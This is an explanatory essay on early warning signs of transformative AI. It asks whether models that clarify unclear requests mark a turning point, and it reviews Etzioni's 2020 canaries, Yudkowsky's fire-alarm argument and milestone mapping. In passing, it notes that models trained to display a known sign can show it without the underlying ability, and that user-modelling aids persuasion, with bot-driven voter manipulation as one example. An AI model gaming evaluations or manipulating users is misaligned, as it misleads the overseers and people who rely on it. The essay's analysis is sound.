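# Early Warning Signs of Transformative AI: Would Models That Clarify What Users Want, and Are Usually Right, Mark a Turning Point?

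## What an early warning sign is, and what this one claims

An early warning sign of transformative AI is an observable event, named in advance, that should raise the estimated probability that transformative or dangerous AI is near. Such signs are of interest because policy-makers find it hard to foresee what a technology will do before people deploy it, and afterwards it may be too late to shape the effects, as Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Most proposed signs are difficult achievements, such as passing a hard examination, writing a long piece of software alone, or producing a new result in AI research. A more modest candidate is a model that notices when a request is unclear, asks or infers what the user means, and is usually right.

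### What counts as transformative

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was making the risks of advanced AI a priority and needed a name for the kind of AI it had in mind. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI, roughly, as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most readers took this to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser partly blamed loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

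Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, widened the term. They based it on "practically irreversible change", which no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. They then distinguished three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI would reach most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cremer and Whittlestone kept the wider sense, in which transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are very large and hard to reverse. This sense is also more useful for warning signs. A system could meet this description without having human-level abilities across the board.

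The definition doesn't specify which effects come first. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025) sketches several possible orders. In one, AI changes little until automated AI research suddenly produces far more capable systems. In another, agents that take on increasingly large tasks transform the economy before that happens. In a third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. A sign that gives years of warning in one scenario could be useless in another, so anyone proposing a sign has to specify which effects it warns of.

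### Signs, thresholds and agents

Cremer and Whittlestone call their warning signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had used the same image a year earlier for his own list. In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts list the milestones on the way to some feared or hoped-for event, graph which milestones depend on which, and pick out those on which many others depend. On this view, a good sign is an ability that puts several others within reach once a model has it.

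A threshold commits people to a stated response once AI reaches a level of ability fixed in advance, whereas a sign only changes what they believe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as defining a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals more risk and calls for stronger safeguards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises against treating indicators as "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events.

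An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to browse, edit files, run programs and send messages. Agents make unclear requests riskier. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user sees a poor answer and tries again. But an agent may already have spent money or sent an email, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PersonaCUABench*.

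### The clarification sign in four parts

A model shows the clarification sign if, when given the kinds of unclear requests people really make, it asks or infers what the user means and is usually right. This sign is a proposal, and nobody has established that it warns of anything.

A request is unclear here if it is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the model needs to carry it out as the user wants. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents, separates requests that lack a goal, context or a constraint. "Clear out this folder" lacks a constraint if the user assumes that the tax records will stay. There is some evidence about what people leave out of research questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and looked at cases in which a researcher reworded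 a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information. Most often it added the scope of the question (45% of the 176), followed by the right technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

"Settles what the request means and is usually right" bundles together four things that a tester can measure separately.

1. The model notices that the request is unclear. This depends on what the model knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example of a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. For the 1967 film the answer is Sterling Holloway and for the 2016 film it is Scarlett Johansson. A model that knows only the later film has no second reading to offer, and from its position the question is clear. Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models could reach more of the valid readings,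 though even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Noticing also has to include leaving clear requests alone, or a model could pass by calling everything ambiguous.

2. The model chooses whether to ask or infer. A clarifying question is a question to the user whose answer settles what the request means. Intent inference is working out what the user wants from the request and its surroundings, without asking. Noticing does not guarantee a sensible choice between them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models that are now old, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among them. Told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models often caught 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. Given the same questions to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. But more questions are not always better. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*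 (2026) describes a set of tasks in which an agent can discover every true requirement from the code, the records or experiments of its own. In such a setting a good agent looks things up and leaves the user in peace, so a count of questions would give it a low mark for doing well.

3. The model reaches the right reading. Both routes can miss. Li and colleagues logged 609 questions that agents put to simulated users, and only 24% of them concerned a requirement that the user had left out. The research agents that Wen and colleagues studied mostly inferred, and filled the gaps from habits learned in training. Their answers still rested on the sources they cited. They fitted what the user wanted to know noticeably less well.

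4. The model acts on that reading. Li and colleagues gave 74 computer tasks to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, once in the original precise wording and again as four simulated people would put them. Average task completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had engaged with what the user asked for and still got it wrong. A further 11% were cases in which the user had told the agent to stop before some step, the agent stopped, and the automatic checker marked it down. So a tester can get this part wrong too, by scoring the written task when the user wanted something else.

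A model can do well on one part of the clarification sign and badly on another, so showing that it "asks good questions" is not enough. "Usually" also needs a number, which surely depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### A turning point in what?

The larger claim about the clarification sign is that its arrival would mark a turning point, after which progress, use or risk would follow a different course. Writers often use such phrases. For example, an undated *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes humanity as "approaching an inflection point in human history". The term could refer to at least three different events, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

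Progress could speed up, most plausibly because AI systems take over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that events would then outrun normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare beforehand. Researchers in the field have their own ideas of what would announce it. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), coding ability came up most often as a concrete near-term milestone, and several participants pointed to the growing length of task that models can finish. (Growth curves seldom show such a moment clearly while it is happening.)

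People could start handing work to models without checking the results. This would be a turning point in how people use AI, and habit, price or pressure at work could cause it without any new model.

A system could also become able to do serious harm, through misuse or its own actions. That ability matters as soon as it exists. As Sarma and colleagues put it, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern well before anyone can buy access to it.

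*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common danger levels for the industry, also separates acceleration from harm. It bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm and its threshold for automated AI research on how much the rate of AI progress increases.

The clarification sign is most directly linked to unchecked delegation. Its link to faster progress is weaker, because a research assistant that can work from a vague idea is more useful than one that needs a full specification, but it still has to be good at research. The link to serious harm seems weakest, since understanding a request for a weapon is a small part of being able to build one.

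### The case for the sign, and the plainest doubt

The clarification sign is attractive because it seems to require so much of a model. To read an unclear request correctly, a model needs some picture of the person asking, since the same words from an expert and from a beginner can call for different things. It needs common sense about which gaps matter, because every request leaves something out and nobody wants to discuss all of it. It also needs to know when it is unsure, which has looked hard. Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) quotes a February 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that an AI usually gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer. A model that asked when it was likely to be wrong, and otherwise went ahead, would supply much of what Tao found missing.

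Earlier work on canaries hints at the same idea. Cremer and Whittlestone tried out their method on progress toward high-level machine intelligence, using interviews with 25 experts. One of the three abilities they picked out was handling things that cannot be seen in a scene, such as intentions, and what a user means is one such thing. The support is modest, since the two of them drew the graph alone and call it far from definitive.

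Understanding what users want is also a bottleneck, because people save little by delegating if they must write a complete specification or compare every result with what they had in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named practical language interfaces as one plausible route to transformative AI, and combining them with powerful decision-making systems as a route to radically transformative AI. An interface that regularly misinterprets what people mean would slow progress on both routes.

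The most obvious doubt is that a model may ask clarifying questions simply because it was trained to. A company that wants this behaviour can write it into the model's rules and train for it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers draft text for such rules, stating that clarifying questions will often be important. The behaviour doesn't require a powerful model either. Fine-tuning on examples was enough to get GPT-3, a 2020 model, to answer clear questions directly and ask about vague ones. Training may also discourage questions. Su and Cardie suspect that their models didn't point out ambiguity because training had rewarded responses that people rate as helpful. In either case, the number of questions a model asks mostly reflects its training and is weak evidence of its understanding.

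Splitting the sign into parts answers some of this doubt. Training a model in good manners can make it ask plenty of questions, but should not by itself make it ask about what the user left out, or make the finished work fit. The parts to watch are therefore whether the model reads the user correctly and acts on that reading correctly. Even then, a model could be usually right simply because it has learned what the typical user wants. The results from Li and colleagues at least fit that worry. Task completion dropped by 27% when the simulated user was an expert and by 42% when it was an older adult with less schooling.

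### Five tests for any sign

Intelligence analysts faced these problems long before AI researchers did. According to Pherson Associates' training slides, *Indicators* (2012), an indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The requirements for warnings about AI are slightly different.

- People can observe it, preferably people outside the company that built the model.
- People can agree in advance on what would count. Pherson Associates ask what "nervous" or "abnormal" means on a list of suspicious behaviour, and "usually right" raises the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues add that even a well-specified milestone tends to start an argument about its significance once a model reaches it.
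- It gives lead time, the time between the sign and the thing it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that their method assumes such a gap, and that some abilities could unlock the next ones very quickly. A well-known pessimistic argument holds that AI will have no fire alarm at all, no signal after which everyone agrees that it is time to act.
- It rarely fires falsely.
- It rarely fails to fire when the danger is real.

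The last two conflict. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather put slightly too much effort into monitoring false alarms than miss a real change, so they would set a low bar for calling something a canary. That is reasonable if an alarm leads only to more monitoring, but less so if each one delays a product or wears down the public's patience. Another problem, which Pherson Associates describe for criminals and spies, is that targets learn the indicators and adapt. This can happen with AI even if a company isn't hiding anything. Once a sign is well known, companies train their models to show it, and it may then appear without the abilities that made it worth watching.

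False alarms weaken a warning sign more than people intuitively expect, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that dangerous AI is near at 10%. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the danger is then near in 100 and not in the other 900. A sign that appears in 90% of the worlds where the danger is near and in 60% of the rest would appear in 90 of the 100 and 540 of the 900. The danger is near in 90 of those 630 worlds, so seeing the sign raises the estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the sign appeared in only 10% of the safer worlds, it would appear in 90 worlds of each kind, and seeing it would raise the estimate to 50%.

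| Sign appears if danger is near | Sign appears if it is not | Estimate after the sign appears | Estimate if it stays absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |

Both signs in the worked example catch 90% of real cases, so the difference between 14% and 50% comes entirely from how often they appear when nothing is wrong. The sign in the bottom row of the table misses most real cases, so its absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but seeing it is more alarming than seeing either of the others. Pherson Associates similarly include in their definition that an indicator should be very unlikely to occur without the thing it indicates. They recommend checking each indicator against every scenario and discarding any that would appear in most scenarios.

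The value of the clarification sign therefore depends on how often it would appear in a world with no danger near. It may well appear often, because every company that sells a model wants it to understand customers, whether or not danger is near. The sign is stronger evidence than the one in the top row of the table only if reading people correctly takes abilities that ordinary product training does not supply.

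## Etzioni's canaries of 2020 and what became of them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that AI would have no fire alarm, meaning that no event short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at everything, would make the whole world agree that it was time to act. He expected signs, but thought people would be able to dispute each one until AGI arrived. In 2020 Oren Etzioni published a list of canaries that he thought would give warning, and enough has happened since to check both claims.

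### Why people stay in a room full of smoke

Yudkowsky took the idea from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A textbook from the New Mexico college CNM describes how, after a few minutes, they let in white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Students who sat alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When students sat in threes, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In another version, each student sat with two actors who had been told to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on. Only one of the ten students reported it. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes, "waving the fumes away from their faces", as the experimenters put it (quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*).

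The groups were small, but a drop from 75% to 10% is large. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react. They all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm changes this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. It is poor evidence of a fire, since most alarms are drills or faults, and smoke under a door is a much better reason to worry. On Yudkowsky's account, an alarm mainly serves to give people shared permission to act, and only secondarily to inform them.

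He gave several reasons why AI would have no equivalent, and two of them apply directly to canaries. The first is that experts change their minds very late about how far off a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

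Even careful forecasters can make such errors. Suppose that a breakthrough has a one-in-twenty chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened the year before. The expected wait is then always twenty years, even just before the breakthrough, and a perfectly informed forecaster would correctly give that answer every year. Warning signs can help only if some steps have to come before others and people can observe them as they happen.

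Yudkowsky's second reason is a selection effect. The first impressive feats that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overrated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess didn't need general intelligence. When AI achieves one of the canaries, there are likewise always two possible explanations, that AI has improved or that the task was easier than anyone thought. A sceptic can choose the second, and by Bayes' rule that possibility makes the canary weaker evidence.

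Katja Grace (2021), who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this but disputed the part about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm also rings. The person alone jumps up to investigate, while the people surrounded by actors stay seated. Grace also cites a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been strangely unwilling to leave their meals. Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation for the deaths. If real alarms often fail to move groups, the lack of one for AI matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

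Grace thinks people usually escape danger because evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment. A reader's summary of Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, COVID and nuclear weapons as risks that had no single moment at which worrying became acceptable. Many people took precautions against them anyway. This view is more hopeful for anyone proposing a warning sign, because the sign can help by adding to the evidence or discussion without convincing everybody at once.

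The embarrassment is real, though. A member of the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk, posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) and then retracted it with an apology, calling it rash. The writer still stood by the forecast of roughly human-level AI but withdrew the call to sound the alarm, saying it was unlikely to produce the coordinated effort the movement needed.

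### Etzioni's list

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described a fire alarm for AI while also arguing convincingly how much time it would leave and saying which projects should start only when it sounded. Etzioni attempted all of this in a February 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. He ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and thought that fears of superintelligence distracted from problems such as unemployment and unfair algorithms. Tired of speculation on both sides, he proposed canaries whose collapse would "indicate inflection points for the field of AI", meaning turning points in its progress.

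Etzioni chose four canaries: programs that formulate their own learning problems, self-driving cars, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation. He ruled out two popular candidates. If a careful judge could not distinguish a machine from a person in a proper Turing test, human-level AI would already have arrived and the warning would come too late. Victories at games such as Go didn't count because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution.

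### Programs that set their own problems

Etzioni gave his fullest explanation of the first canary that October, when the philosopher John Etchemendy interviewed him for Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He argued that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins fish. The parents catch the fish, chew it and put it into the chicks' mouths. Similarly, people define the problem, choose how to represent it and prepare the data, and the machine does only the last step, finding statistical regularities. The canary would be a program that decides what it wants to learn, labels the data and writes the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a model's answers are so that training can reduce the error. Etchemendy thought this was the best of the four canaries.

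By late 2026, machines meet parts of this definition. Language-model agents can write training code, pick a loss function and label examples, so much of the labour that Etzioni credited to people no longer requires them. It is less clear whether machines set their own problems. In the conversations that Wen and colleagues collected, for example, human researchers still supplied the questions, and an agent that designs an entire experiment has usually been given its goal by a person.

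The missing part, wanting to learn, may not matter much for safety. AI that speeds up AI research is equally dangerous or useful whether or not it has that desire. Companies that set formal thresholds for AI that does AI research don't ask about its motives. So a strict reader of Etzioni could still consider this canary alive long after the change it was supposed to warn of.

### Self-driving cars

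Etzioni wrote that limited self-driving cars should go on the road as soon as they reduce accidents, but that the second canary would fall only with human-level driving. His standard included handling unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the best measure of where this stands. It gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before (Waymo, *2025 year in review*, 2025). In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026), and by 1 September it ran a commercial driverless service in 13 (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles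 Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but on 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million trips each week", the level it had announced in March. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* notes that the cars were by then driving some 6 million miles a week, about 50% more than in the second quarter. Empty driving may partly explain why mileage grew faster than reported rides, since Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

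Waymo's cars have passed the human standard on safety but not on breadth. eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* quotes the company's figure of a more than tenfold reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers. But most people with a licence can drive in a city they have never seen, while Waymo opens its cities one at a time. The canary has therefore fallen in Phoenix or San Francisco, but not for a driver who wants to cross the country. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company's advantage has held up as it has grown to 50 million miles a quarter, so the gap will probably keep closing, but no single date will mark the canary's fall.

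The response has also been local. People who follow Waymo discuss fleet sizes, new cities and empty miles, which are sensible topics for a taxi company. Few observers would see a new robotaxi service in Tampa as a reason to work on off-switches for superintelligence. In this respect, the selection effect worked as Yudkowsky expected. A system that can do little else turned out to be able to drive well, so success at driving is weaker evidence about general AI than Etzioni assumed.

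### AI doctors

The third canary, an AI doctor, would need more breadth. Machines could already read medical scans in 2020, but Etzioni considered that task too narrow to count. An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and handle unforeseen situations.

Utah has gone furthest in the United States towards giving AI a doctor's legal powers. In January 2026 it became the first state to formally test AI prescribing, as Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported. A patient with a chronic condition picks a drug from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions from a chatbot made by Doctronic. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case on. The service excludes commonly abused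 painkillers and ADHD drugs. Human doctors reviewed every order in the first phase, with full automation to follow.

This canary did cause alarm, mostly among doctors. The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In March, 11 of its members called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions that an automatic renewal could miss. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* also quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who said that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". The programme still grew. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October four companies were running pilots and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

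Renewing a prescription is a small part of a doctor's work, so by Etzioni's definition the canary is still alive. The Utah case also shows a flaw in using a profession as a warning sign. The chatbot could prescribe because the state waived its own rules, and an equally able chatbot elsewhere could not. The date AI doctors "arrive" would reflect liability law, lobbying and doctors' interests at least as much as the state of AI. Permission could come years after AI was able to do the work, or before it was ready.

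### What "it" refers to

Etzioni tested the fourth canary on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He told it, "My trophy doesn't fit into my carry-on because it is too large", and asked what he should do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one.

The sentence follows a pattern called a Winograd schema, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a test. Grammatically, "it" could mean the trophy or the bag, and a reader can tell which only by using knowledge of the world. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. Etzioni found it hard to believe that AI was about to take over the world if it couldn't tell what "it" meant.

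This was an early form of the clarification sign, since the test measures whether a machine can work out what an unclear sentence means. However, it covers only the easy part, because the trophy sentence has one right reading that any competent speaker can supply. The right reading of "Clear out this folder" depends on what a particular user wants to keep, which knowing about folders in general won't reveal. Even Alexa's task had a harder part, since whether to check in the trophy, post it home or buy a bigger bag depends on the traveller.

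The dialogue canary fell first, and quickly. A commenter on an online reply to the article noted that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had already raised the best machine score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%. People score about 92%, so a single model had closed more than a quarter of the gap. Another commenter doubted that a perfect score would mean much, because a test with such a rigid format is easy to train for.

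In the Stanford interview, Etzioni was still unimpressed. He said that GPT-3 merely computed the probability of the next word, which was far from understanding. He would make any Turing test candidate take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including essays, before he chatted with it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than three years after the article. OpenAI had built it on the same next-word principle, with further training on people's ratings, and it could hold a substantive conversation on almost any topic. Later models passed professional exams, as the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues noted.

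The models that Su and Cardie tested could converse fluently but did not habitually ask what somebody meant. A model can therefore pass the test that serves as Etzioni's fourth canary and still lack part of the clarification sign, so passing the test doesn't show that the sign has appeared.

ChatGPT is the closest thing AI has had to a fire alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, describes a rise in public awareness after ChatGPT's release, and then much more attention to safety. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. But the explainer also notes that AI had met various proposed benchmarks without most people concluding that AGI was close. A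 popular product and some well-known names moved opinion, which looks more like the gradual process that Grace described than a response to a canary.

### "Ample time"

Etzioni wrote that once a canary on his list collapsed, human-level AI would still be far enough off to leave "ample time" to build dependable off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross. He agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about evil AI before then was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

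Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, answered the article line by line in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* (2020). He largely accepted the canaries, and thought a machine that could do a doctor's job, or set its own learning problems, would mean that human-level AI was not far away. He rejected the conclusion that preparation could wait for a canary, because preparing might take several years or even many, and people who waited would then start too late. He compared Etzioni to someone who refuses to fund disease control until a local epidemic is spreading. He also rejected the idea that only someone with an exaggerated fear of tiny risks would prepare early, since people buy insurance and wear seat belts against dangers that he thought less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI.

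Kokotajlo also accused Etzioni of contradicting himself by saying both that human-level AI would be close when the canaries fell and that there would still be plenty of time. This was a little unfair, because human-level AI could be much closer than expected and still be decades away. In the article Etzioni called a fallen canary an early warning of "breakthroughs on the horizon", and in the interview he said it would mean that AI was a lot closer than people had thought.

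The disagreement is about whether the lead time is longer than preparation takes. Waiting is safe only if the lead time is reliably longer, and Etzioni did not estimate either period.

Events since 2020 favour Kokotajlo on the time needed. AI companies did write red lines for themselves, in the form of capability thresholds. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was still proposing common ones in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT, and separate company thresholds fall well short of what Etzioni promised. Somebody also has to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold and be able to stop it if it has, which is harder than writing the thresholds down.

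"Ample time" also needs a starting point, and the canaries did not provide one. One of the four was met within three years, two are being met gradually, and the first has been partly met, though whether that counts is unclear under its definition. A government that had adopted Etzioni's list in 2020 would have had to decide whether to start counting from ChatGPT, the first driverless taxi or a prescription in Utah, and the debate would have used up some of the time.

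Kokotajlo himself guessed that AI would probably not formulate its own learning problems within ten years. That timeline looks too slow now that agents design and run training experiments. The error strengthens his main argument, because a person who may be wrong about timing in either direction has more reason to start early.

Etzioni's position had some merit. In 2020 few people knew that the systems to worry about would be language models, so some early preparation was bound to focus on the wrong systems. Attention is also limited, and the unfair algorithms he worried about were already hurting people. But a commenter on Kokotajlo's reply argued for starting early even without knowing what the technology will look like, because research can show which of several routes to advanced AI would be easiest to make safe. That knowledge is most useful before anyone has committed to a route.

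### Mapping milestones

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement, and other people made different lists. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked readers of the forum LessWrong where else he could find claimed warning signs of AGI. One commenter pointed him to a collection of reasons why current methods would never reach human-level AI, and suggested using each one to derive a warning sign. For example, if somebody says that current methods can't build good causal models of the world, then a system that builds them is a warning sign. This method quickly produces many signs but doesn't show which of them matter most.

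Cremer and Whittlestone offered a method for choosing canaries. It starts with one specified event for the canaries to warn of, then proceeds in three steps.

1. Experts name the milestones on the way to the event. The trick is to ask people only about what they know. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of what human-level AI would require, but they know where the methods they use every day fail. Psychologists can say which human abilities they find missing in machines. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, much as the reply to Ngo suggested.
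2. The experts draw a causal map. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. If the group knows more, it can mark A as strictly necessary for B. Members can draw their own maps first and then merge them in discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree.
3. They look for the milestones that matter most to the rest. One kind has many outgoing arrows, so reaching it unlocks several others. Another kind is a bottleneck, a single milestone that blocks the way to something important and has no route around it.

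Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate their method with the example of manipulating voters online. They would interview the people who run such campaigns about what holds them back. One likely answer is that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the abilities a more convincing bot needs, and might identify a milestone such as sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes and emotions in text, as the canary.

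Their larger example concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. They drew three candidate canaries from their expert interviews. The first is variable binding, the ability to form separate, abstract representations and keep track of which goes with which. On their map, it underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The second is flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations when new information comes in. The third is the ability to handle things that can't be seen, which leads to reasoning about causes on the map.

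These have little in common with Etzioni's four canaries. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that whenever someone proposed a fire alarm, someone else would soon propose a different one.

Pronouns provide a rough test of the map. To decide whether "it" is the trophy or the bag, a model has to track which object is supposed to go inside the other, which is a simple form of variable binding. Language models learned to resolve such pronouns by training to predict text, without any laboratory first announcing that it had solved variable binding. The models may have acquired that ability along the way, in which case the arrow on the map is right but nobody could have observed the canary, or they may have found another route, in which case the arrow is wrong. Either way, someone waiting for variable binding to arrive as a separate milestone would have missed the change.

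Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge weaknesses in their method. A poorly understood milestone probably contains several smaller ones, and splitting it can change which points on the map have the most arrows. The map is also less reliable for more abstract events, and human-level AI is extremely abstract. A wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research. Even an accurate map carries a risk, because a clear picture of which abilities unlock the others is also a plan for building them. They still prefer a shared map to each researcher relying on a private one that nobody else can inspect.

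### The clarification sign on a map

The same steps can map the clarification sign alongside related abilities. The map below is only an illustration, and no panel of experts has drawn or checked it. Its event is a turning point in use, when people hand over unclear tasks without checking the results. This event was chosen because it is the turning point most closely linked to the clarification sign. The milestones are the four parts of the sign, the abilities those parts seem to need, and two further abilities that build on the same underlying ones.

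| Milestone | Arrows lead to | Number of arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Has an accurate picture of the person asking | noticing the gap; choosing to ask or infer; right reading; persuading people | 4 |
| Knows when it is unsure | noticing the gap; choosing to ask or infer; finishing long tasks | 3 |
| Knows which readings are possible | noticing the gap; right reading | 2 |
| Notices the gap in the request | choosing to ask or infer | 1 |
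| Chooses to ask or infer | right reading | 1 |
| Reaches the right reading | acting on the reading | 1 |
| Finishes long tasks | acting on the reading | 1 |
| Acts on the reading | people delegate without checking | 1 |
| Persuades people | none on this map | 0 |

To illustrate the arrows, suppose a user asks an agent to "book something for Friday". A model with a good picture of this user can infer that she hates early flights and means the conference in Lyon, so it can tell which missing details matter, pick the right city and avoid asking about the hour. Without that picture, it would have to ask about everything or guess. The same knowledge of her likes and fears would help a model persuade her, which is why one arrow leads to persuasion.

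The clarification sign is a poor canary by the count of arrows. Each of its four parts leads to only one further milestone, and most of the arrows start from the underlying abilities. The exact counts aren't very reliable. Without the arrow to persuasion, for instance, the top two rows would tie. Someone who thinks that correctly understanding what users want also makes AI much better at research would add an arrow there and give the sign more weight. But they would have to give a reason for the arrow, which others could then dispute.

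Models that clarify what users want, and are usually right, would help people delegate safely, but people can delegate without them. This sign could be a bottleneck if nobody will delegate an unclear task to a model that misreads it. However, people can write out precise instructions, which is tedious but possible, or they can stop checking results because they are busy or because earlier results were good, which requires no new ability.

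Its position near the end of the map also limits how much warning it gives. Once a model interprets unclear requests correctly and acts on them well, the only remaining step is for people to notice and relax. The two abilities at the top of the table would give earlier warning, if testers can measure them directly. For example, testers could send a model the same unclear request from two people with different histories and see whether its interpretation changes in the right way. They could also ask how sure it is of each interpretation and compare its answers with how often it is right. A model that had only learned to ask polite questions should do badly on both tests.

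## Do models notice an unclear question and ask about it?

Single factual questions are the simplest test of the first two parts of the clarification sign: noticing that a request is unclear and deciding whether to ask about it. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films, and a tester can list the readings in advance. The tester also has to know when a good assistant would ask, because sometimes it is better to answer an unclear question directly.

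### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists worked out the relevant rule in the 1960s and called it the value of information. Information is valuable to the extent that it improves the decision that follows, so seeking it makes sense only if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) connects this idea to computer scientist Eric Horvitz's principles for software assistants. Horvitz wanted an assistant to allow for uncertainty about the user's goals and to resolve the important uncertainties through dialogue, while considering the drawbacks of that dialogue.

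The main drawback of a clarifying question is that it interrupts the user. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to the user, a wrong one −20 and a question −2. If a model is 70% confident that it knows what the user means, answering at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first has an expected value of 10 − 2 = 8, if the reply settles the matter. With a confidence of p, answering at once is worth 30p − 20, so it is better than asking only when p is above about 93%.

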